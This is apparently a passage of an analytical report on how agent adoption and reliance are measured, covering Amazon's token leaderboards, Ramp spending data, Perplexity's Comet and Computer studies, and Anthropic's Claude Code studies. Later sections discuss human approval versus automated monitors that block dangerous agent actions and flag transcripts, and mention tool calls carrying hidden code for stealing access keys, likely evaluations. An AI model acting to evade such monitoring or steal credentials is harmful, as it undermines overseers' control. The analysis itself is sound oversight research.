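Amazon's engineering leaders say the token counts still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". They attribute this partly to higher productivity on the teams that have embraced AI most, and partly to others falling behind. The correlation is plausible, since a few people padding their counts would not necessarily erase a difference between whole teams. But strong teams may both adopt new tools early and deliver more, which would produce the correlation even if the tokens contributed little. And if the outputs include the number of code changes, part of the correlation is automatic, because agents write code changes.

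The memo's most useful advice is to investigate the extremes. Terkowitz asks managers to find out why the lowest tenth of AI users aren't using it effectively, and to check whether the heaviest users are delivering correspondingly more. If an engineer's work doesn't benefit from AI, Terkowitz writes, "that is a finding, not a failing". Managers who follow this advice use the count only to decide where to start asking questions, which is about all it can be used for.

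Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI to write useful code. This comes closer to showing that someone used the result, but much depends on how Amazon decides which code is useful. Developers could game this measure too, for instance by splitting one change into five.

### Whether a target can turn trial into habit

There is a reasonable case for rewarding AI use even if people will game the reward. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Amazon's tokenmaxxing didn't sound "very healthy", but added that most people won't try something new without an incentive. The first attempt with an agent often goes badly, and a person who gives up then never learns which tasks it does well. A target might keep people trying after a bad start, and through a slump in enthusiasm like the one Microsoft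 saw among its early-career staff.

But a leaderboard is badly suited to this purpose. It gives the greatest rewards to people who already use AI heavily, and no amount of use counts as enough. Someone who has never opened Kiro has little chance of ranking high and may not try. A weekly-use target encourages that person more directly and gives heavy users no reason to run agents all night, though one trivial prompt a week might satisfy it.

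The best evidence for the defence would be use that continues after the employer removes the target. Amazon could follow the people who first tried Kiro while the leaderboard was running and count how many still delegated tasks from their jobs to it three months after 29 May. Token totals would be a poor comparison because they should fall as people stop padding, even if the defence is right.

Even then, AI use was rising across the industry, so some of these people might have taken it up anyway. Amazon told Fortune that only some employees used KiroRank, so they could be compared with the rest, but those who joined a ranking were probably keener on AI to begin with. It would be better to drop the targets in randomly chosen teams first and compare those teams with the ones that kept them. Closing KiroRank also didn't fully remove the pressure to use AI, since managers could still see usage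 and engineers were told in the October memo that it mattered.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Amazon announced that many people had become familiar with AI tools, but that describes successful trial use, which is only the first half of the defence. Staff who asked for the leaderboard back after it closed had evidently enjoyed the contest, but that doesn't show whether they were delegating more work. The employee who enjoyed automating prompts may even have learned something useful about running agents, but Amazon would need to know whether they ever applied it to their job.

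### Spending as evidence of reliance

Company spending seems harder to fake than a login, since someone has to pay the bill. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 US businesses. The first figures below come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, and the October figures come from *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

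| Businesses, by AI spending per employee | Per employee per month, as published by mid-June 2026 | Per employee per month, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $10,199 |
| Top 10% | $611 | about $801 |
| Median business | $11.38 | $16.32 |

In both sets of figures, the top 1% spent more than 600 times as much per employee as the median business. A separate Atlanta Fed survey (2026) found a smaller but still large gap. More than half of the firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. An average across all businesses therefore mostly reflects a few heavy spenders. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly token spending grew 13-fold in the year to January 2026, but this could have happened with very little change at a typical firm.

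A login takes an employee a few seconds and costs the employer nothing extra. An extra $7,000 a month for each employee uses up a budget, so a finance director has good reason to review the spending. If a company knows what it is buying and keeps paying after such a review, someone there probably finds the purchase worthwhile, which makes such spending better evidence than a count of active users.

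But the employer, not the employee, pays for padded token counts, so the needless tasks at Amazon created real costs. Outsiders can't distinguish that spending from spending on useful work. Companies can also overspend by accident. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that one unnamed company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in a single month because it hadn't limited employees' usage. At the low end, the median of $11.38 is about the price Ramp gives for a seat on a business chatbot subscription, and companies usually pay for a seat whether or not anyone uses it.

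Spending per employee may not reflect how much employees use AI. Ramp counts rented computing infrastructure as well as subscriptions and tokens, according to TechInformed. A start-up with six staff that sells a chatbot to thousands of shops could be in the top 1% even if its own staff never delegated a task, because it uses the tokens to answer the shops' customers. Some of the heaviest spenders may well be in this position, since they are mostly technology, finance and professional-services firms with venture capital.

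*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents ran evenly around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14%. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The figures count against the idea that most tokens go to agents running non-stop, whether on real work or padding. They are weaker evidence of supervision, because an agent that handles orders or invoices unattended will also do less on Sunday if customers buy less that day. Timing also doesn't measure reliance, since the bookkeeper relies completely on an agent that works only on Fridays.

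## Perplexity's Comet: who tries a browser agent and who keeps using it

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, Comet Assistant, that can edit documents, send emails, book flights and shop on a person's behalf. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released Comet in July 2025. People who use Comet at home have no manager watching their token counts, so they have less reason to pad their use than Amazon's engineers did. But many are curious, and some will try the agent only once, to watch it click through websites.

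Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analysed hundreds of millions of desktop queries in Comet from 9 July to 22 October 2025. The queries include ordinary questions as well as requests to the agent. Yang works at Harvard, and the other five authors worked for Perplexity, which supplied the data. Because the results are shares and ratios, outsiders can't tell what fraction of Comet's millions of users ever tried the agent.

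### What makes someone an adopter

Yang and colleagues define an agentic query as one in which the agent takes control of the browser or acts in an outside application, such as an email or calendar program. Web searches and calculations don't count, because they fetch information without changing anything. An agent adopter is anyone who made at least one agentic query during the study.

One request is therefore enough to count, even if the person never uses the result or comes back. Microsoft's habitual tier at least requires activity in nine different weeks.

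The definition of an agentic query is better than the definition of an adopter. It gives fairly good evidence of handover, since a question about a quarterback wouldn't normally qualify. The researchers also removed the sample queries that Comet shows to new users. Some errors remain because software classifies each query by whether the person seems to want the agent to take over the browser, and about one in ten of the queries it labels agentic is not. These errors hardly matter for someone with a hundred agentic queries, but a single one can cause a person who only asked a question to be counted as an adopter.

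The study leaves out business and government accounts, whose users may be especially likely to depend on an agent. It also leaves out anyone who deleted their account during the period, which probably removes some of the people who tried Comet and stopped using it.

### The adoption and usage ratios

Two ratios compare groups of users:

Agent Adoption Ratio = group's share of agent adopters ÷ group's share of Comet users

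Agent Usage Ratio = group's share of agentic queries ÷ group's share of Comet users

Suppose Comet has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are nurses. If 400 users try the agent and 60 of them are nurses, nurses make up 15% of adopters but 10% of users, so their adoption ratio is 1.5. If the adopters make 10,000 agentic queries and nurses make 500 of these, or 5%, their usage ratio is 5% divided by 10%, or 0.5. Nurses in this example are more likely than other users to try the agent, but they use it much less.

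The real data contain milder versions of this. Hospitality workers had the highest adoption ratio of any occupation, 1.36, but a usage ratio of 1.04. Students' adoption ratio was average, at 1.00, but their usage ratio was well above average, at 1.26.

The largest differences were between people who got access at different times.

| Access began | Who got access | Share of users | Share of adopters | Share of agentic queries | Adoption ratio | Usage ratio |
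|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 1.79 | 4.40 |
| 13 August | Subscribers paying $20 a month | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| 2 October | Everyone | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The average user in the July group was about twice as likely to adopt the agent as the average user in the October group, and made nine times as many agentic queries. But the July group had up to 106 days in which to make queries and the October group had 21. The ratios don't adjust for this, so they are weak evidence that early users kept using the agent while later ones only tried it. Per available day, the average July user made less than twice as many queries. Among adopters, the July group made about four times as many queries per person in five times as many days, so October adopters may have used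 the agent slightly more per day, though they were still in their first three weeks, when curiosity is strongest.

The table shows that use was concentrated in the early groups, but not how it was distributed among individuals. A few thousand enthusiasts could account for most of the July group's queries. The most useful missing figure is the share of adopters who made only one agentic query.

Yang and colleagues describe adoption as growing steadily, but they plot cumulative adopters, a number that can't fall even if everyone leaves. About 60% of adopters arrived after 2 October, and this rush of beginners would also affect any incident rate. About half of all agentic queries came in the same three weeks. These figures allow a rough check on whether earlier users had left. The October group made 32.7% of all queries, so the two earlier groups made roughly 17% of the total in those 21 days.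 They made the other 50% or so over the previous 85 days, at a lower daily rate. As a group, then, the early users hadn't abandoned the agent. However, some of them were still joining during those 85 days, and a shrinking core of heavy users could produce the same totals.

### What people asked the agent to do

Productivity accounted for 36% of agentic queries and learning for 21%, which together make up the study's headline figure of 57%. The productivity category includes minor requests, such as grouping browser tabs by topic. Across all topics, 55% of queries were for personal use, 30% professional and 16% educational. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of all queries. A student who submits the agent's answers has handed over a task and used the result, even if their teacher disapproves.

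The detailed categories show how far people let the agent go.

| Type of request | Included searching or filtering | Included the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93% | 9.5% booked |
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% booked |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% booked |
| Email | 49% | 9.6% sent |

Most travel requests therefore stopped before anyone spent money. Some of these people probably used the agent's work by buying the flight it found themselves. Others were planning trips they would never take, and their records look the same as those of the people who bought flights.

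People's next agentic query was also usually on the same topic as their last, especially for productivity, learning and careers. They were least likely to stay with travel, perhaps simply because most people don't travel every week. This is weaker evidence of lasting use than it sounds, because two consecutive queries may be a minute apart. A student who asks for help with three questions in one quiz counts as staying with learning, even if they never open Comet again. The calculation also excludes anyone who made only one agentic query, since they have no next query.

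### Did people change, or did casual users leave?

Yang and colleagues report that users shifted over time from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, which they call more cognitively oriented. To show this, they compared the topics of everyone's first agentic query with the topics of all agentic queries. A shift in that comparison doesn't require anyone to change. Suppose 100 people try the agent:

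| | People | First queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about travel once and leave | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Use the agent ten times for coursework | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Coursework as a share of the total | | 20% | 71% |

In this example, coursework rises from 20% to 71% because people drop out, although each person kept asking for the same kind of thing. The real shift could come from drop-out like this, from people moving on to harder tasks, or from both. The timing may also have contributed, since the study ran into the autumn term and Perplexity gave university students early access in September. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain a small rise in educational use, and they caution that the period is too short for a systematic study of change.

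Evidence from a chatbot suggests that drop-out, or at least differences between users, is the more likely main cause. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Users as a whole moved towards more complex tasks, but individuals changed little. Changes across the population were about three times as large as changes within individual users, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. Future heavy users also behaved differently from the start. This doesn't settle the question for Comet, because an agent might change habits more than a chatbot does as people discover what it can do.

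Perplexity already has data that could settle much of the question of whether individual users shifted from travel to coursework or the travel planners dropped out. The researchers drew a random sample of 100,000 agent users and collected all their agentic queries. They could group these users by the week of their first agentic query, then check who was still using the agent one, two and three months later. If those who stayed began with travel and moved to coursework, individuals changed how they used the agent. If they asked for coursework from the beginning and the travel planners stopped using the agent, drop-out explains the shift. Comparing people who started in different seasons would help separate either effect from that of the school year.

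Retention figures depend on whether they count people who stop using a tool and later return. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a study of an AI tool for searching patients' records, counts a user as retained in month three if they used the tool at all that month, even if they skipped months one and two. This rule suits an accountant who works in cycles, and it means retention can rise as people return. *State of AI* (2026) reports such a rise for some DeepSeek models, as users who had left came back.

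### How ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users

A novelty effect is a rise in use that happens because something is new and fades as people get used to it. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI also released in July 2025, seems to have had a large one. Its use peaked around launch, when four million paying ChatGPT subscribers used it each week, about 11% of those active weekly. Within a few months, that number fell below one million. The Information reported these figures from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, who said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security.

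These weekly totals don't give a retention rate, but they do set an upper limit on one. If fewer than a million people used the agent in a later week, then fewer than a quarter of the peak week's four million users did. The true share could be far lower if many of the later users were new. That share also leaves out people who needed the agent only once a month.

Comet's users may have behaved differently from ChatGPT Agent's, since they chose to install a browser, while ChatGPT subscribers found the agent inside a product they already had. But the Comet study ended 20 days after the general release, and a study of ChatGPT Agent that ended so soon would have recorded its peak use but not the later decline. *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI announced more than ten million weekly users across its coding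 agent Codex and its new ChatGPT Work. The same caution applies to this figure because ChatGPT Work had been out for less than two weeks.

### Search and Computer on the same tasks

In February 2026, Perplexity released Computer, an agent that can run code, create files and act in other applications. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Computer with Perplexity's question-answering product, Search, over the 90 days to 27 May. Three of its four authors worked for Perplexity.

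People tend to send harder tasks to an agent than to a search engine, so to compare the two fairly, the researchers looked for people who had opened a session in each product with almost the same words. They converted each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. This produced 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people. They included a Computer session only if the agent had done something beyond research, such as running code or writing a file.

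| Measure | Search | Computer | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average running time per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes | System records |
| Sessions that the user stopped | 3.4% | 3.7% | System records |
| Responses followed by clear dissatisfaction | 2.9% | 1.3% | What the person did next |
| Average time to finish the task, including human work | 269 minutes | 36 minutes | Mostly assumptions |

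Yang and colleagues didn't time the people in the last row. They estimated those times by assuming how long a person would need for each of the agent's actions, such as 15 minutes to write a file. They also assumed ten minutes of human oversight for every Computer task. Asking an AI model to estimate the human time gave a similar figure, 227 minutes, and Computer keeps its advantage unless the assumed times are about seven times too long. So the agent probably saves a lot of time on work that someone would otherwise have done. It saves no time in trial use, but the method would still count hours of saved work for the Patagonian itinerary, whose owner would never have planned the trip by hand.

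The dissatisfaction figures cover only sessions in which the person wrote again, so they miss anyone who read a bad answer and left. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* (2026) also objects that someone who accepts a polished but wrong result counts as satisfied. Yang and colleagues take the low rate of stopping as a sign that people trust the agent to finish, but a person who has lost interest can close the window instead.

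Matching corrects for differences in the person and the wording of the task, but it doesn't show why someone sent the same request to both products. They may have been comparing the two, which is trial use, or they may have tried Computer because Search gave a poor answer. Matching also excludes any task that people would never give to a search engine. The bookkeeper wouldn't ask Search to prepare her invoices, so her Friday routine would never form a pair. This design may therefore leave out the tasks for which people rely on Computer most.

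In a sample of 100,000 Computer queries, between 5.3% and 6.0% were about exploring what the product could do, and the share was falling. Yang and colleagues think users were moving from exploration to production, but the fall could again reflect curious people leaving. The true share of trial use is probably higher, since a test query about a made-up holiday would count as travel. By the end of the 90 days, cumulative Computer queries had reached 84 times the first-week total. Constant use would have produced about 13 times, so use grew, but this total doesn't separate new users from returning ones.

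The best evidence of reliance comes from interviews with 25 active Computer users, several of whom had moved from single requests to scheduled jobs. One type of job assembled a regular report for company leaders and posted it for review. Another ran at weekends, summarising the week's emails and meetings and proposing priorities for the next week. Users also said the agent kept up with work they had neglected, such as collecting overdue payments. The researchers recruited only active users, who may have remembered their successes best, and they don't report how many had set up scheduled jobs. Perplexity could count these jobs across all its users, check how many were still running after three months, and see whether anyone opened the results.

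## Claude Code: reading delegation from approvals, interruptions and running time

Some of the people Perplexity interviewed leave an agent to work on a schedule. Anthropic has tried to measure more generally how much people leave agents alone, mostly using records from Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so most of its users hand over at least part of a task, but they differ in how much they hand over and how closely they watch.

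Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to study autonomy, which is roughly how far an agent works without human direction or oversight. Autonomy and reliance often occur together, since people who depend on an agent often stop supervising each step, but either can be high when the other is low. A student can let an agent spend an hour building a game that nobody will play, and a hospital clerk can depend all day on an agent that fetches one patient's record at a time, as instructed.

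### Running time

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude Code started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

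Anthropic considers these long turns more revealing than the median because they reflect the most ambitious uses. They are also very rare. A typical session has about four turns, so if the long ones were spread evenly among users, each user would see one every 250 sessions. A small group of enthusiasts probably accounts for most of them.

Turn length also depends on how fast the agent works. If a developer asks for the same tests every week and a new model writes them in half the time, her turns get shorter even though she delegates just as much. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes. Turns also get shorter when several helper agents share the work, or when a model asks more questions, because each question ends a turn. The median could therefore have stayed flat even if people were handing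 over bigger tasks to faster models.

New users change the figures too. Suppose two in every thousand turns by experienced users last more than 45 minutes, and newcomers never have turns that long. If newcomers come to account for half of all turns, the overall rate falls to one in a thousand, even though nobody has changed how they work. Something like this may have happened in early 2026, when the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

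Anthropic suggests that the decline may also have occurred because people returned from their holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. If so, some of the longest turns around New Year came from projects where little was at stake. A developer who spends 40 seconds having the agent fix a fault in a payment system may rely on it far more than someone who leaves it running over Christmas to build a game.

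The rise before January was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation and that users may have been building up trust. I'd expect the rise to be somewhat smooth anyway, because people take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

The study also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with turn length, because it describes how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. People also have good reason not to leave an agent alone with a task that long if it has a 50% chance of failing.

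### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file. Users can instead let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions.

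People who give an agent more freedom also interrupt it more. A new user who sees the agent about to edit the wrong file can refuse when it asks for approval. Once she turns on auto-approval, the agent starts the edit without asking, so she has to interrupt to stop it. She corrects the same mistake in both cases, but only the second correction counts as an interruption.

Anthropic sees the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent. That is plausible, but longer turns also leave more time for an interruption, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry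 on alone. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the records don't show whether they were watching.

The experience curves also lose everyone who quits. Suppose 100 people try Claude Code and never change their habits:

| | Start | Reach 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Always use auto-approval | 20 | 10 |
| Always approve actions by hand | 80 | 15 |
| Share using auto-approval | 20% | 40% |

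As with Comet, the real curves could reflect both drop-out and changes in habit. They include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, including weekends. These people may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic could check this by measuring how often they used auto-approval in their first 50 sessions.

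Even if individuals do change, auto-approval is weak evidence of reliance. It is safest to use on a throwaway project, where mistakes don't matter. A developer who maintains payment software might approve every command by hand and still need the agent to meet her deadlines. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, since people may interrupt because they care about the result or are about to give up.

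Records from Anthropic's own staff provide somewhat better evidence of growing delegation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions is less likely to reflect neglect because results improved at the same time, although Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded. Anthropic (2025) also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and conducted 53 interviews, and the responses supported the view that AI was radically changing developers' work.

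### From approving actions to monitoring agents

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and recommends asking whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

The evidence supports the point about friction better than the point about safety. Many experienced users have moved away from approving each action, and a rule requiring approval would make them go back to it. But the study didn't compare how many harmful mistakes people missed under each method. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding mandatory approval, which would make its agents slower to use. Still, it has a good case that approval can become a formality. Someone who has to approve 40 actions in a session may stop reading them, so there would be very little oversight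 even though the log showed 40 approvals.

Programming is also unusually easy to monitor, because developers can test and review code before release. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. Interrupting an agent also can't undo some mistakes, such as an email already sent to the wrong client.

A narrower rule could require approval only for actions that people can't undo. A typical Claude Code session has four turns with about ten actions each, so requiring approval for every action would produce about 40 requests. In a separate sample of agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, the narrower rule would produce about one request every three sessions, and people are more likely to read requests that are so infrequent. The comparison is rough because the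 figures come from different kinds of use, and software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably for the rule to work.

People who supervise many agents can't read everything the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. Staff responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring chains of automated tasks, which the paper calls "meta-work".

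Software now does much of the monitoring too. One system at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions that August. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. A low blocking rate may mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the system misses some attempts. Because software now does this monitoring, a lack of human approvals no longer shows that an agent is unsupervised.

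### A million separate actions

To study agents beyond Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude then rated each call, taking into account the agent's instructions and the preceding conversation.

| Feature of the tool call | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
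| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appears irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in these records. In a sample that Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one who wasn't there. For example, a transcript may contain a customer's message only because an agent is moderating it. The records may also miss some human involvement, such as when someone at a company checks the finished work in a program that Anthropic can't see.

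A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users, who supervise less closely, use Claude Code for more of the complex tasks.

Requests reach the API separately, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which ones belong to the same session. If the bookkeeper's invoicing agent used the API, Anthropic could see it open a folder, look up a rate and write a file. But it couldn't reliably tell that those actions were part of one Friday's work, or that the same agent came back the following Friday. The sample therefore can't show whether requests come from one person's weekly routine or many people's experiments.

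Sampling individual calls also over-represents agents that make many calls per task. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls for one task, while a reminder agent makes four calls for each of 50 tasks. Each agent accounts for half of the 400 calls, but the coding agent did only one of the 51 tasks. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, but its share of tasks may have been much smaller.

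The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, for the same reason. An agent might make 29 harmless calls to prepare an invoice and one irreversible call to send it. Only 3.3% of its calls would be irreversible, even though every completed invoice involves one. If tasks averaged 30 calls and none included more than one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls would correspond to 24% of tasks.

Anthropic also couldn't tell tests from production use, meaning use in real operations, so a security team's test could look like a real attack. Some agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency, but the study couldn't establish whether the trades took place. The group of actions with the highest average risk involved hidden code for stealing access keys, and Anthropic believes that many of these attempts were evaluations.

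Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks of whether a computer system was working properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic intends the scores for comparing actions, not as exact measurements. Even so, autonomy is a poor measure of reliance, because a clinic could depend heavily on the record retrieval and barely notice if the automated checks stopped.

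### What people hand over, and for how many hours

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring handover. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

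This describes delegation better than running time does, because a faster model doesn't change who chose the approach. It also shows that people can hand over most of the execution while keeping control of the goal. Each instruction from someone the model rated an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Expertise here means knowing the task, not knowing how to program. For example, Anthropic would count an accountant with no Python experience as an expert if they spelled out the rules for a script that reconciles accounts and spotted its mistake in a month-end case.

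The study has some evidence about whether people use the result. It counts a session as a "verified success" if the model classifies the person's aim as achieved and the transcript contains at least one firm sign of this, such as passing tests, the user's explicit confirmation or a commit, which saves a change in a project's history. About 30% of sessions by people in software occupations met this standard, compared with 26% for people in other occupations. The rest didn't necessarily fail, since many useful sessions leave no such evidence. A commit suggests that someone kept the code at least briefly, while a passing test shows only that it worked. Anthropic can't observe whether people later used or discarded the code.

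Trial use is hard to remove from these figures. The model classified about 7.7% of sessions as having no clear goal, and some of those were probably people trying the agent out. But someone testing the agent might also ask for a website for an imaginary bakery, and that session would have a clear goal and could even count as a verified success.

The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it would miss someone like the bookkeeper once she set her agent to run by itself on Fridays. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June *Economic Index* report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

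According to the study, Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week "using the tool", but the meaning of that figure depends on what counts as an hour of use. Suppose a developer starts three agents at nine o'clock and each works for two hours. She spends half an hour writing instructions and reading results, and leaves the program open until five. Her use that day could count as half an hour of her own work, two hours of elapsed running time, six hours of combined agent work, or eight hours with the program open.

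| What counts as use | Hours in one day | Hours in a five-day week |
|---|---|---|
| Her time writing and reading | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Time when at least one agent is working | 2 | 10 |
| All three agents' working time added together | 6 | 30 |
| Time the program is open | 8 | 40 |

The rest of Anthropic's data suggests that typical sessions alone can't produce 20 hours a week. Four turns of 45 seconds are three minutes of agent work, so a person would need 400 such sessions. Long turns, a few very heavy users, several agents working at once or time spent with the program open could account for the rest. The 20-hour figure needs its definition alongside it, especially when it is compared with a working week. If the figure counts only the person's attention, it has the same weakness as ActivTrak's dwell time.

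Three outside groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude's chatbot and Claude Code. More than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This suggests that people don't use AI only for trivial work. But researchers can often tell from a conversation that a task sounds important without being able to tell whether the person acted on the answer.

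Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code telemetry with productivity measures from GitHub, where developers store and review code. An employer with both kinds of record could check whether long turns led to code that colleagues accepted, but it would still have to find out whether anyone missed the agent when it was unavailable.

### Code written and work led

Two of Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of the company's work appear to conflict. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code, according to The Decoder. But in August, Claude led only about 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

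The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

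The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. In between, AI assists, collaborates and then leads. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

| AI's part in the work, August 2026 | Share of measured work |
|---|---|
| Collaborates, leads or works entirely alone | Over 90% |
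| Leads or works entirely alone | About 26% |
| Works entirely alone | None |

The research ratings also give a figure over 90% if they count all work in which Claude at least collaborated, instead of only the work it led. Claude can write all the code for an experiment while a researcher decides what to test, notices that the results look wrong and chooses what to do next. That experiment would count toward Claude's share of the code but not toward the share of work it led.

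Thresholds also affect the trend. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so its share rose more than 26-fold in six months. Part of that rise could come from many tasks that were already near the threshold and needed only slightly less human direction to cross it. The total also depends on how tasks are weighted. Cleaning up a data file and choosing the design of a new model are both tasks, but the second can determine what hundreds of people do for months.

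Even with a separate model as the judge, Claude's ratings of its own contribution could be too high or too low. Both models could share the same blind spots, and work records may leave out a conversation in which a researcher settled the main question, which would make Claude's share look too large. But in the February study, Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, and the same tendency here would make the 26% too low. Anthropic could ask the employees who did a sample of the tasks to rate them independently and publish how often they agreed with the model.

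The code figure is easier to calculate, but it depends on which code is counted. The 90% includes experiments and scripts that may be run once and never used again, while The Decoder puts Claude's share of production code at over 80%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be much less than ten times as productive, and guessed that the gain would be less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code".

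Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate from a different figure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if each line is as useful and as concise as before, several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption about the code, which Redwood Research doubted. If an agent writes 800 lines where a person would have written 100, and most of the extra lines are charts and tests that nobody would have bothered with before, a researcher may still only have time to interpret two experiments instead of one.

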